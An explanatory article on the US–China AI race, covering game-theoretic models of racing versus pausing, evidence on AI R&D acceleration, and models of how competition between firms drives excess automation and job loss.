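# Regulating the AI race between states to prevent mass unemployment, social disorder and political collapse

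## The AI race and the social dangers attributed to it

The AI race is the competition, chiefly between the United States and China, in which each side speeds up its development or use of artificial intelligence for fear of falling behind. Both governments and companies take part. Critics see sudden dangers in the race, such as accidents and new weapons. They also fear a slower danger, that machines may take over human work faster than workers, employers and welfare systems can adjust. This could cause mass unemployment, deep inequality, unrest and, in the worst case, the fall of governments. Neither country had mass unemployment by December 2026, so the worry is about whether it will come and how quickly.

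### Who competes, and for what

The main American competitors are companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their Chinese counterparts include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The US government relies on export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods such as AI chips and chip-making machines to another country. These controls deprive Chinese firms of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) outlines the Chinese government's push for self-reliance in technology and, under a 2025 plan called "AI Plus", for the spread of AI through industry, public services and government. The lead is the number of months by which one country's best models are ahead of the other's.

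Companies compete for income, while states also want military strength and influence over other countries. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, raised all three aims in an essay of September 2026. He called AI a strategic industry, wrote that whoever has the better algorithms for perceiving and striking will hold the initiative on the battlefield, and complained that certain countries monopolise the industry's standards. That same weekend, President Trump said that whoever wins the AI race "wins".

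The race between companies and the race between states intensify each other. Companies that face fewer rules can release stronger models sooner. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a 2026 Financial Times column in the Irish Times, cites the historian Niall Ferguson's argument that rivalry with China largely explains why the United States has left its own companies unregulated. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 paper, documents this argument in practice. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a Senate hearing on AI in 2025, he said that America would beat China by innovating faster, and that European-style rules would only burden its developers.

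Those releases then alarm the other government. Chen's essay names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws, and describes this leap as a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. From Beijing's point of view, the capability alone meant that two private companies competing for customers had changed the balance between states.

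Some scholars doubt that the race between states exists in the form American politicians describe. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction, that almost only Western voices promote its stronger versions, and that many of them stand to gain from it. On this view, the real race is between companies, most of them American. The sceptics have a point about the goal, since China's AI Plus plan aims to put AI to use everywhere rather than to build one decisive machine first. But Chen also calls AI a new arena of strategic rivalry among major powers, so by September 2026 Americans were certainly not alone in describing AI as a rivalry. The distinction may matter less for employment than it seems, because a country that hurries to put AI into every factory and office could displace workers sooner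 than one that hurries to build the most capable model.

### Displacement, disorder and collapse

Displacement is the loss of people's jobs or tasks to machines. It includes dismissals and jobs that employers never advertise because software now does the work. The unadvertised jobs are harder to count because nobody receives a dismissal notice.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on others and that the decision-maker therefore ignores. Suppose an insurer replaces two hundred claims clerks with an AI system. Its accounts include the wages it saves but not the unemployment benefits, the business that nearby shops lose or the harder job search that other clerks face, so it has no financial reason to weigh those effects. Governments can behave in the same way. When one loosens its rules to get ahead, it puts pressure on its rival to loosen too, and people in the rival country bear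 part of the cost.

Social disorder here means riots, political violence and mass unrest that the authorities do not contain by ordinary means. It excludes strikes and a single night of unrest that the police and courts deal with. Political collapse is the breakdown of a regime or of a state's ability to govern. An election in which voters remove the government over lost jobs is an ordinary backlash, because the losers hand over power and the state keeps functioning. In China, no national election can remove the Communist Party, so discontent that would cost an American party its majority has no such outlet. This is one reason why Chinese officials use "political security" largely to mean the security of the party's rule.

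### The pace in late 2026

The most detailed outside evidence on speed comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with clear answers, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

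The figure is based on an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found the index growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or the company tunes its models to tests less than others do. The estimate is imprecise because it varies so much with the method, though every version is above 1.

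Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and they saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. The race limits how much of this outsiders can check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

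A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If total progress doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, the algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra assumes a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms requires both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, output grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain without extra compute takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra estimates that it takes roughly ten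 times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

The end point of such a process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away, but allows that the estimates may be wrong or bottlenecks may appear. The extrapolation is based on about a year of faster progress at one company. It also concerns what models can do, and employers may take a long time to reorganise their work around a model that can already do a job.

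### How the two governments describe the danger

American leaders talk mostly about the danger of losing the race. On 13 September 2026, as some heads of US AI companies were calling for a slower pace, reporters asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules. He answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He favoured "guardrails" but said the scenarios described by AI's critics would not happen. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said the same day that Congress would not take the lead on AI safety rules and that losing the edge over China would threaten national security. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Reuters and Axios, reports both remarks. The Biden administration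 had similar priorities. Journalists quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* recalled that its senior officials worried about job loss, but that every background conversation came back to China.

Chen Yixin's essay, which appeared that weekend in the magazine of China's internet regulator, lists six risks, which concern political security, cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign monopolies on technology, the governance of society, and warfare. Unemployment is not among them. He attributes the political threat to "hostile forces" who use AI to produce rumours and stir up conflict cheaply and in bulk. In the Chinese text, which 金融界 reposted as *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), the section on society covers opaque algorithms, poisoned data, misuse of personal information, unclear responsibility for automated decisions, and laws that lag behind the technology.

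The ministry had linked jobs to stability before. In November 2023 it warned that replacing human workers in some fields could affect China's economic, social and political security, according to South China Morning Post's *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology* (2023). In July 2025 it accused foreign actors of using networks of online accounts to destabilise Chinese society by exploiting labour disputes and other subjects, as Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025) reported. It is unclear why the 2026 list leaves jobs out, though a warning about them would have been awkward alongside a national plan to put AI into every branch of the economy.

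China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) describes Chen's remedies as closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform for monitoring risks, and faster lawmaking. They do not include slowing AI development, and Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) notes that Beijing dismissed American calls to do so. Xi Jinping had set the tone in a July speech, which the state news agency Xinhua commented on in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). He said that AI must always remain under human control and that countries should not stretch the idea of national security to cover it. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

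### Where the worry comes from

Researchers had connected the AI race with social dangers before today's frontier models existed. In 2018 Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, published a research agenda for the governance of AI that listed labour displacement, inequality and racing among the risks of advanced AI. That same year, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race is itself dangerous because it can help to bring one about. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) took up their point and added that once people see AI research as a fierce competition, ethical considerations start to look like impediments, and developers drop them.

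*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites ÓhÉigeartaigh's later, stronger conclusion that "US-associated actors" had almost entirely constructed the story of China racing for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The same paper observes that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, even if it is not racing now. The sceptics' position is therefore less reassuring than it first appears, because rhetoric can lead to a real race even if neither side wanted one.

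### From race to collapse

The fear is that rivalry will make companies and states speed up AI, displacing workers before they can find other work. Mass displacement would then lead to unrest, which would grow until a regime falls or a state can no longer govern.

Each link can fail. A shortage of chips or electricity may hold AI back even if rival states are eager to advance it. Employers may adopt it slowly, or may hire people for new tasks as machines take over old ones. Displaced workers may have savings, benefits or relatives to rely on, and many people who lose their jobs never riot. Governments survive most unrest, through concessions, elections or force. If each of the four steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four happening would be one in sixteen. Nobody knows the real odds. But long unemployment for millions of people is more likely than collapse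 because it requires fewer steps, and it would be a grave harm even if every government survived it.

Regulation can also act at each link. States can agree to hold back together if they have verification, a way to check that the other side keeps the agreement. A single country can try pacing, which limits how fast the capabilities of frontier models grow without stopping development, or a moratorium, which temporarily stops a stated activity such as training larger models. Further along the chain, a government can charge employers for the costs that automation imposes on others, support people who lose their work, and give them lawful ways to express their anger. A government can pay benefits to displaced workers without its rival's cooperation, but if it slows its own laboratories while its rival's continue at full speed, it may lose months of its lead. Supporters and opponents of a slower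 pace disagree most about how much of the lead it would lose and whether it could prevent the loss.

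## Why states race when all would prefer a slower pace

Two governments can both prefer a slower AI race and still rationally choose to race. The usual explanation comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A race can be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither state can do better by changing only its own choice, even though both would be better off if they paused together.

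### A game between two states

Suppose that two states must each choose to race or to pause, with payoffs given by illustrative numbers. If both make the same choice, each gets 50. If one races alone, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Racing also creates a risk of disaster, such as the loss of control over a powerful AI system, and a disaster reduces each state's payoff by 200 no matter who caused it. If both pause, there is no such risk. A state's expected payoff is therefore 50, 80 or 20, minus 200 times the probability of disaster.

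Suppose the risk is 5% if one state races and 15% if both do. A lone racer expects 80 − 0.05 × 200 = 70, and the state that paused expects 20 − 10 = 10. If both race, each expects 50 − 0.15 × 200 = 20. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, because racing gives 70 instead of 50 if the rival pauses, and 20 instead of 10 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and end at 20 when they could have had 50 by pausing.

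Higher risks change the game:

| Risk if one races / if both race | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 15% | 50 | 80 − 10 = 70 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| 20% / 30% | 50 | 80 − 40 = 40 | 20 − 40 = −20 | 50 − 60 = −10 |
| 20% / 40% | 50 | 80 − 40 = 40 | 20 − 40 = −20 | 50 − 80 = −30 |

At 20% and 30%, each state does best by copying the other. If its rival pauses, a state gets 50 by pausing and 40 by racing. If its rival races, it gets −20 by pausing and −10 by racing. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to hold back. At 20% and 40%, pausing is better whether the rival pauses (50 against 40) or races (−20 against −30), so neither state needs a treaty to stop.

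All three results follow from the same rule. A state gains by racing if doing so adds less than 15 percentage points to the risk of disaster, whatever the total risk. Racing always raises its share by 30, from 50 to 80 or from 20 to 50, and each percentage point of added risk reduces that gain by 2. If the rival's racing had already made disaster 35% likely, a self-interested state would still join in, raising the risk to 40%. It would also ignore the harm to its rival, which is an externality. With risks of 5% and 15%, the first state to race gains 20 and its rival loses 40.

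### Safety, information and the timing of the race

In the worked game the risks are given, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) they depend on how much safety each competitor gives up. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much a team minds a rival's victory. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, which, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, implies that it affects them all equally.

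Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. The leader can set its safety level up to Δ higher than the second team's and still win. The second team cuts its safety to overtake, the leader responds by cutting its own, and this continues until winning dangerously is no better for the second team than losing to a safer one. The leader's safety level is then Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, or 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the winner's AI has a 30% chance of being safe. Halving the enmity doubles that to 60%.

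*Racing to the precipice* also reports that extra teams and more information about rivals can both increase the danger. A team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it in front, whereas a team that knows nothing about its rivals cannot tell how much safety it would have to give up to win. If the same holds for states, good intelligence about a rival's laboratories would be dangerous in a close race. But each team in this model chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot use the information to respond to a rival's move.

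Evolutionary models assume that players copy strategies that have worked for others, rather than calculate perfectly. In these models, the value of regulation depends on how soon someone can achieve supremacy in AI. If it can happen soon, players who ignore safety win and society is worse off, so rules against unsafe development can help. But private and common interests conflict only within a certain range of risk, and a rule that ignores this range may miss its purpose. If supremacy is far off, society benefits from more risk-taking under some conditions, and a rule that enforces caution then does harm. These results hold with more than two competitors and when one player's recklessness sets everyone back. The right policy therefore depends on the length of the race, which regulators cannot measure in advance.

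### When a worse disaster does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first released in December 2025, looks at the end of a race, when either state could deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do all human cognitive work. Let *V* be the value of the AGI, π the probability that it is safe, *D* the cost of ruin to each state, *I* the cost of deploying it, and *S* the share of the value that goes to the state that comes second. The two states can expect:

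Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A state deploys once leading is better than following. The ruin term is the same whether the state leads or follows, so it cancels out. The threshold is therefore *V* = *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π], which does not depend on the size of the disaster.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that deployment costs 10, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, ruin means a loss of 200, and the follower gets nothing. A state will then deploy once the AGI is worth 12.5. If it considered only whether deployment was worth the risk, it would wait until the AGI was worth 62.5. Tan calls the gap between these two values the "suicide region". Doubling the loss from ruin to 400 raises the second value to 112.5 but leaves the first at 12.5, so a worse disaster widens the gap. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a state that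 refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, and a more destructive war gives it more reason to refrain.

States have even more reason to race when they trust their own safety methods more than their rivals'. If a state thinks its AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, deploying first reduces its expected loss by 0.1 × 200 = 20. That exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so the state would deploy its AGI to forestall a more dangerous one even if it gained nothing else from doing so. In this model, the governments that most fear disaster may race hardest if they think their rivals are careless.

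The cancellation depends on the model comparing leading only with following, never with both states waiting. In the terms of the worked game, racing adds no risk because somebody will deploy anyway. That may be true in the last weeks of a race, but it is much less convincing years earlier, when one state's restraint could still affect the other's plans. Tan acknowledges this difference and contrasts the result with a model from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which states choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from an AI that escapes control exceeds the advantage of being first.

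### When a state would pause out of self-interest

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma model on which the case for racing usually rests. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, may bring smaller benefits than its advocates believe, and leaves less time for caution and for societies to adapt. If this is right, the payoff of 80 for racing alone in the worked game is too high, and other states will soon join any state that starts to race.

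Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, whose authors include Dung, worked out how bad a catastrophe must be before a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interest. Their two states either pause, which is fully safe, or race with a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*. For a state with safety level *s* and a rival with safety level *s′*, the expected result is:

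P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s′*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s′*)*C*]

Racing raises the chance of winning and lowers *s*. In this model, *C* can exceed 1, so losing control can be much worse than losing the race, unlike in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology (0.1 on the model's scale), the formulas give two thresholds. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each copies the other, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever its rival does. These ranges match the three rows of the table. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence (0.2) lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the outcome.

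Unequal states can also end up in what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, which does not occur in the symmetrical game. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. The frontrunner then does best to pause and the laggard to race, whatever the other does. The frontrunner gains little from extra speed, while the laggard has almost no other way to win. This is the theoretical basis for the American worry that a pause would let China catch up.

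Roussel and colleagues think that people increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium more plausible. Their evidence includes open letters, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. This is good evidence about the views of researchers and the public, but weaker evidence about those of the few people who would decide on a moratorium. President Trump's remark in September 2026 that the critics' scenarios would not happen is evidence against their claim.

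### Hidden progress

Governments repeatedly adjust their pace in response to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this kind of interaction between two firms. Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, both firms face a hazard, a probability per unit of time, of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

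The outcome depends on where the hazard lies relative to two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

In one of the paper's examples, where the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9, two players would both do better by pacing together than by racing. But a player slightly ahead gets 0.3448 if it races from the start, and 0.3396 if it slows down until its rival draws level and the rival then keeps racing. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going, because the leader gains by slowing down only if its rival slows down too.

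So far each player can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new capability becomes visible only when its owner deploys it, after a lag *L*. A player that has promised to pace can secretly run at full speed and gain a head start of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival finds out. With a lag of six months and safety knowledge advancing at half of full speed, the head start equals three months of full-speed work. When the hazard is intermediate, pacing breaks down once the lag passes a threshold, because the head start is then worth more than the mutual pacing it ends. Pacing holds at any lag when the hazard is high enough, and at none when it is low. Earlier disclosure helps sustain pacing in the intermediate range, for instance through an embedded evaluator, an outside inspector with lasting, employee-like access to an AI company.

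This result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which information increases the danger, because players use information differently in the two models. In a single decision, a team uses it to judge how much safety it must give up to win. In a continuing relationship, a player can use it to detect cheating and respond, which makes cheating less attractive. Tan expects both effects at different times. Reliable monitoring would calm a race while both sides are far from deployment, but near the end, a side that learns its rival is about to finish could rush to deploy an unsafe system first. On this reasoning, openness is most useful early, and an agreement reached near the end may come too late.

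### How much speed a prize adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and coordinating. In its model, three AI companies each decide what share of their compute to spend on capability research during a "takeoff period", which runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys the stakes of all three, while finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

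A company accepts a month of delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by at least a certain amount, called the hurdle. For three companies acting as one, the hurdle equals the discount rate *r*, which is 0.25% a month. For a company that races, it is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of companies, κ measures how strongly an early finish improves the odds of winning, and π is here the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is larger than *r* because each company counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds, and the second term comes from the contest for the prize. With three companies, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the terms are 0.75% and 7.5%, so the hurdle is about 33 times as high as under coordination.

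In Gan's analysis, companies that race finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. A rule that could delay them by at most 12 months would lower it to 47%. If one company adopts the common rule's pace alone, its rivals reduce the share of compute they devote to research only from 50% to 35%. The risk then falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the rule binds everyone. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary safety agreement with AI and chip companies, would not slow the race because it does not limit speed.

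The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing companies would behave as the scenario assumes. The model therefore does not predict how fast companies will go, but it does show that shared risk and impatience alone could not make them go that fast, so a strong contest must also be driving them. If the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25%, the racing hurdle drops to about 7 times the coordinated one, and the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The general pattern holds, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on a probability that experts disagree about. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, whom a common rule for American companies would not bind.

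### How people and language models play the race

All of these models assume players respond to incentives in a particular way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* with people recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and earned 1 point against a Safe rival or 0.6 against an Unsafe one. Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps and earned 2.4 points against a Safe rival or 2 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it.

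The player in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie, but could then lose everything. The chance of losing everything was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under a 60% maximum had a 30% chance of losing everything. A player who finished behind kept the points from the rounds, with no risk of losing them.

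Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, that a higher maximum risk would make people play more safely and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data from 338 participants supported neither. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. An exploratory analysis found that the rival's last move had a clearer influence. When a player was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe.

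The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often after a round in which both had played Safe, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move. After a round in which only the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The more cautious interpretation is that people match their rivals' choices, as players do in the worked game at 20% and 30%, where the outcome depends on trust.

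Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with seven language models and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven recurring patterns. People showed all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Identical incentives produced very different behaviour, which is a reason to be careful about predicting a government's conduct from a table of payoffs.

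Some of the models may not have understood the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues therefore treat their results as exploratory. A government that used language models to simulate a rival's decisions would first have to check that the models understood the game.

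### Where the models are weakest

Nearly all the models of states have two players and treat each as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues concede that real policy comes from many actors inside each country who play games of their own, such as American parties, which face a presidential election every four years. A president may value a visible lead before the next vote more than a lower risk ten years later. Adding teams also increases the danger in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, and adding companies raises each company's hurdle in Gan's. Two-player models therefore probably understate the pressure to race, at least where several American companies compete with each other as well as with China.

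A second simplification is that the race has a finish line. Tan assumes that whoever comes second gets almost nothing, and in Roussel and colleagues' model the race ends when one side builds superintelligence. If the benefits come gradually, as factories and offices adopt AI, the second state gets a good part of them. With the invented numbers used above, a follower's share of 25% doubles the value at which a state deploys in Tan's formula, from 12.5 to 25, and an equal split removes the reason to go first. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has no finish line, profits flow continuously and players still race when the hazard is low.

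The assumption that both sides see the same risk may be the most misleading. Suppose one state believes the risks are 20% and 40%, and the other believes they are 5% and 15%. The worried state pauses and the confident one races, whatever the other does. By their own estimates, the worried state gets −20 and the confident one gets 70, and neither has a reason to change course. The two would have to agree on the facts before both would hold back, so shared research on the dangers could make mutual restraint possible where a promise to slow down could not.

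### Unemployment as a harm at home

In most of these models, the harm that might restrain a racer is a disaster that strikes everyone, whereas mass unemployment and unrest mostly hurt the country that automates. If the United States automates its offices quickly, most of the people who lose their jobs will be Americans, and so will the voters and protesters the government has to face. A state can avoid this domestic harm by slowing down on its own, so the harm still affects its decision about how fast to go.

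In the version of the worked game with risks of 5% and 15%, both states race. Suppose that racing also lowers the racing state's payoff by 25 through lost jobs and unrest at home. If the rival pauses, racing now gives 70 − 25 = 45 and pausing gives 50. If the rival races, racing gives 20 − 25 = −5 and pausing gives 10. Each state therefore pauses out of self-interest, without a treaty, trust or inspectors. When both states raced, the risk of shared disaster already lowered each one's expected payoff by 30, and that did not stop them. The smaller loss of 25 does stop them, because it falls on the state that causes it.

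Tan reaches a similar result in a different way. If a state that deploys unsafe AGI must also bear a private penalty that its rival does not, that penalty stays in the equation and raises the threshold for deployment. A penalty of 200 would raise the threshold in the earlier example from 12.5 to 62.5. The penalty Tan has in mind is a deposit that the developer forfeits if its AI is unsafe. The comparison with unemployment is imperfect because displacement comes from AI that works well, so better safety research would not reduce it and might speed it up by making employers more willing to rely on machines.

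Harm at home probably deters racing less than this calculation implies, because part of the harm crosses borders. If automated Chinese firms undercut American ones, American workers can lose their jobs even though their own government held back. Suppose a racing state bears 15 of the 25 in harm itself and inflicts the other 10 on its rival. Racing while the rival pauses then yields 55, compared with 50 if both pause, so each state would again prefer to race alone. Political collapse could spread even further, through refugees, financial panic or the loss of control over nuclear weapons. A government may, however, welcome moderate unrest in a rival country, which gives it no reason to help the rival avoid it.

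States can also treat the development of AI separately from its use. Unemployment results from what employers do with AI, while much of the military and diplomatic advantage comes from having the best models. A government worried about jobs could restrict automation in the country's offices and factories while still pushing its laboratories to develop AI faster. Domestic harm is therefore a better reason to slow the adoption of AI than to slow the development of the most advanced models. This harm should matter most to a country whose strategy depends on rapid adoption, such as China with its AI Plus plan.

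Relief for workers removes some of the pressure on a government to slow down. If benefits and retraining cut the harm racing does at home from 25 to 5, a state gets 65 from racing and 50 from pausing when its rival pauses, and 15 from racing and 10 from pausing when its rival races. Both states then race again. Protecting workers is still worth doing for their sake, but a country that relies on it alone may keep its people secure without reducing the shared danger.

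The experiment gives another reason for doubt, because players were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, even though a setback fell only on the player who had taken the risk. The players were strangers playing for small sums, while a cabinet has advisers and more time to think. Still, a government will feel the harm at home only if it comes early enough and falls on those in power. A lead over a rival shows up within months on every new test of AI models, whereas job losses may appear years later, under another government, and be spread across many employers who each made a sensible decision.

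## How competition between firms can displace workers too fast

Firms race each other as states do, and competition can lead them to automate more than is good even for themselves. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the wages it saves, but the worker then spends less, and most of that lost spending would have gone to other firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this mathematically, with firms that automate too much even though they foresee the damage.

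### One replacement among ten firms

Suppose ten firms sell equal amounts of the same product. A worker at one of them earns 100, and an AI system can do the job for 80, so replacing the worker saves the firm 20. The worker recovers 40 of the lost wage through benefits or a worse job and is left 60 poorer. If workers spend half their income on this product, the ten firms together lose 30 in sales.

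Each firm bears 3 of that loss. The firm that replaced the worker gains 20 − 3 = 17, while the other nine lose 27 between them, so the group is 10 worse off. If every firm replaces one worker, each saves 20 but loses 30 in sales, leaving it 10 worse off than if none had. A firm that held back alone would do even worse, because it would still lose 27 from its rivals' decisions and would give up its own gain of 17. The firms are in the same prisoner's dilemma as the two states that both race when both would rather pause.

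A tax of 27 on each replacement corrects the firm's choice by making it bear the full cost of 30, so it would lose 10 by replacing the worker. A tax of 18 would also prevent this replacement. The tax of 27 still allows replacements that benefit the group. If AI could do the job for 65, the saving would be 35, and a firm paying the tax would replace the worker and gain 5, the same amount the ten firms would gain together.

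### The model behind the example

The model has *N* identical firms, each with the same number of tasks and one worker per task. A worker costs *w* and AI costs *c*, so automating a task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Displaced workers recover a share η of their lost income, and workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's product. Each automated task therefore removes demand of

ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

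which in the example is 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30.

Some tasks suit AI better than others, so the model adds an integration cost that rises with each further task, at a rate *k*. A firm stops automating when the saving on the next task only just covers this cost and the firm's own share of the lost demand, ℓ/*N*. The share of tasks that firms automate is then:

- (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* if each firm decides alone
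- (*s* − ℓ)/*k* if all firms decide together to maximise their joint profit

The difference between them, ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, is the excess automation. A firm's best choice does not depend on what its rivals do, so better forecasts or talks between firms would not change that choice.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with AI that costs 30% of the wage, workers who recover 30% of their lost income, and half of income spent in the industry. With *k* equal to the wage, the formulas give these results:

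| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Profit gained by automating, as a share of the highest possible | Wage income lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 35% | 100% | 25% |
| Two | 53% | 75% | 37% |
| Seven | 65% | 27% | 46% |
| Very many | 70% | 0% | 49% |

Competition makes excess automation worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the demand it destroys. A monopolist bears all of it and stops automating at 35%. With very many firms, automation doubles and the owners' entire gain disappears, so they lose along with their workers. In the model, the danger is therefore greatest in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support, rather than in those a few giants dominate.

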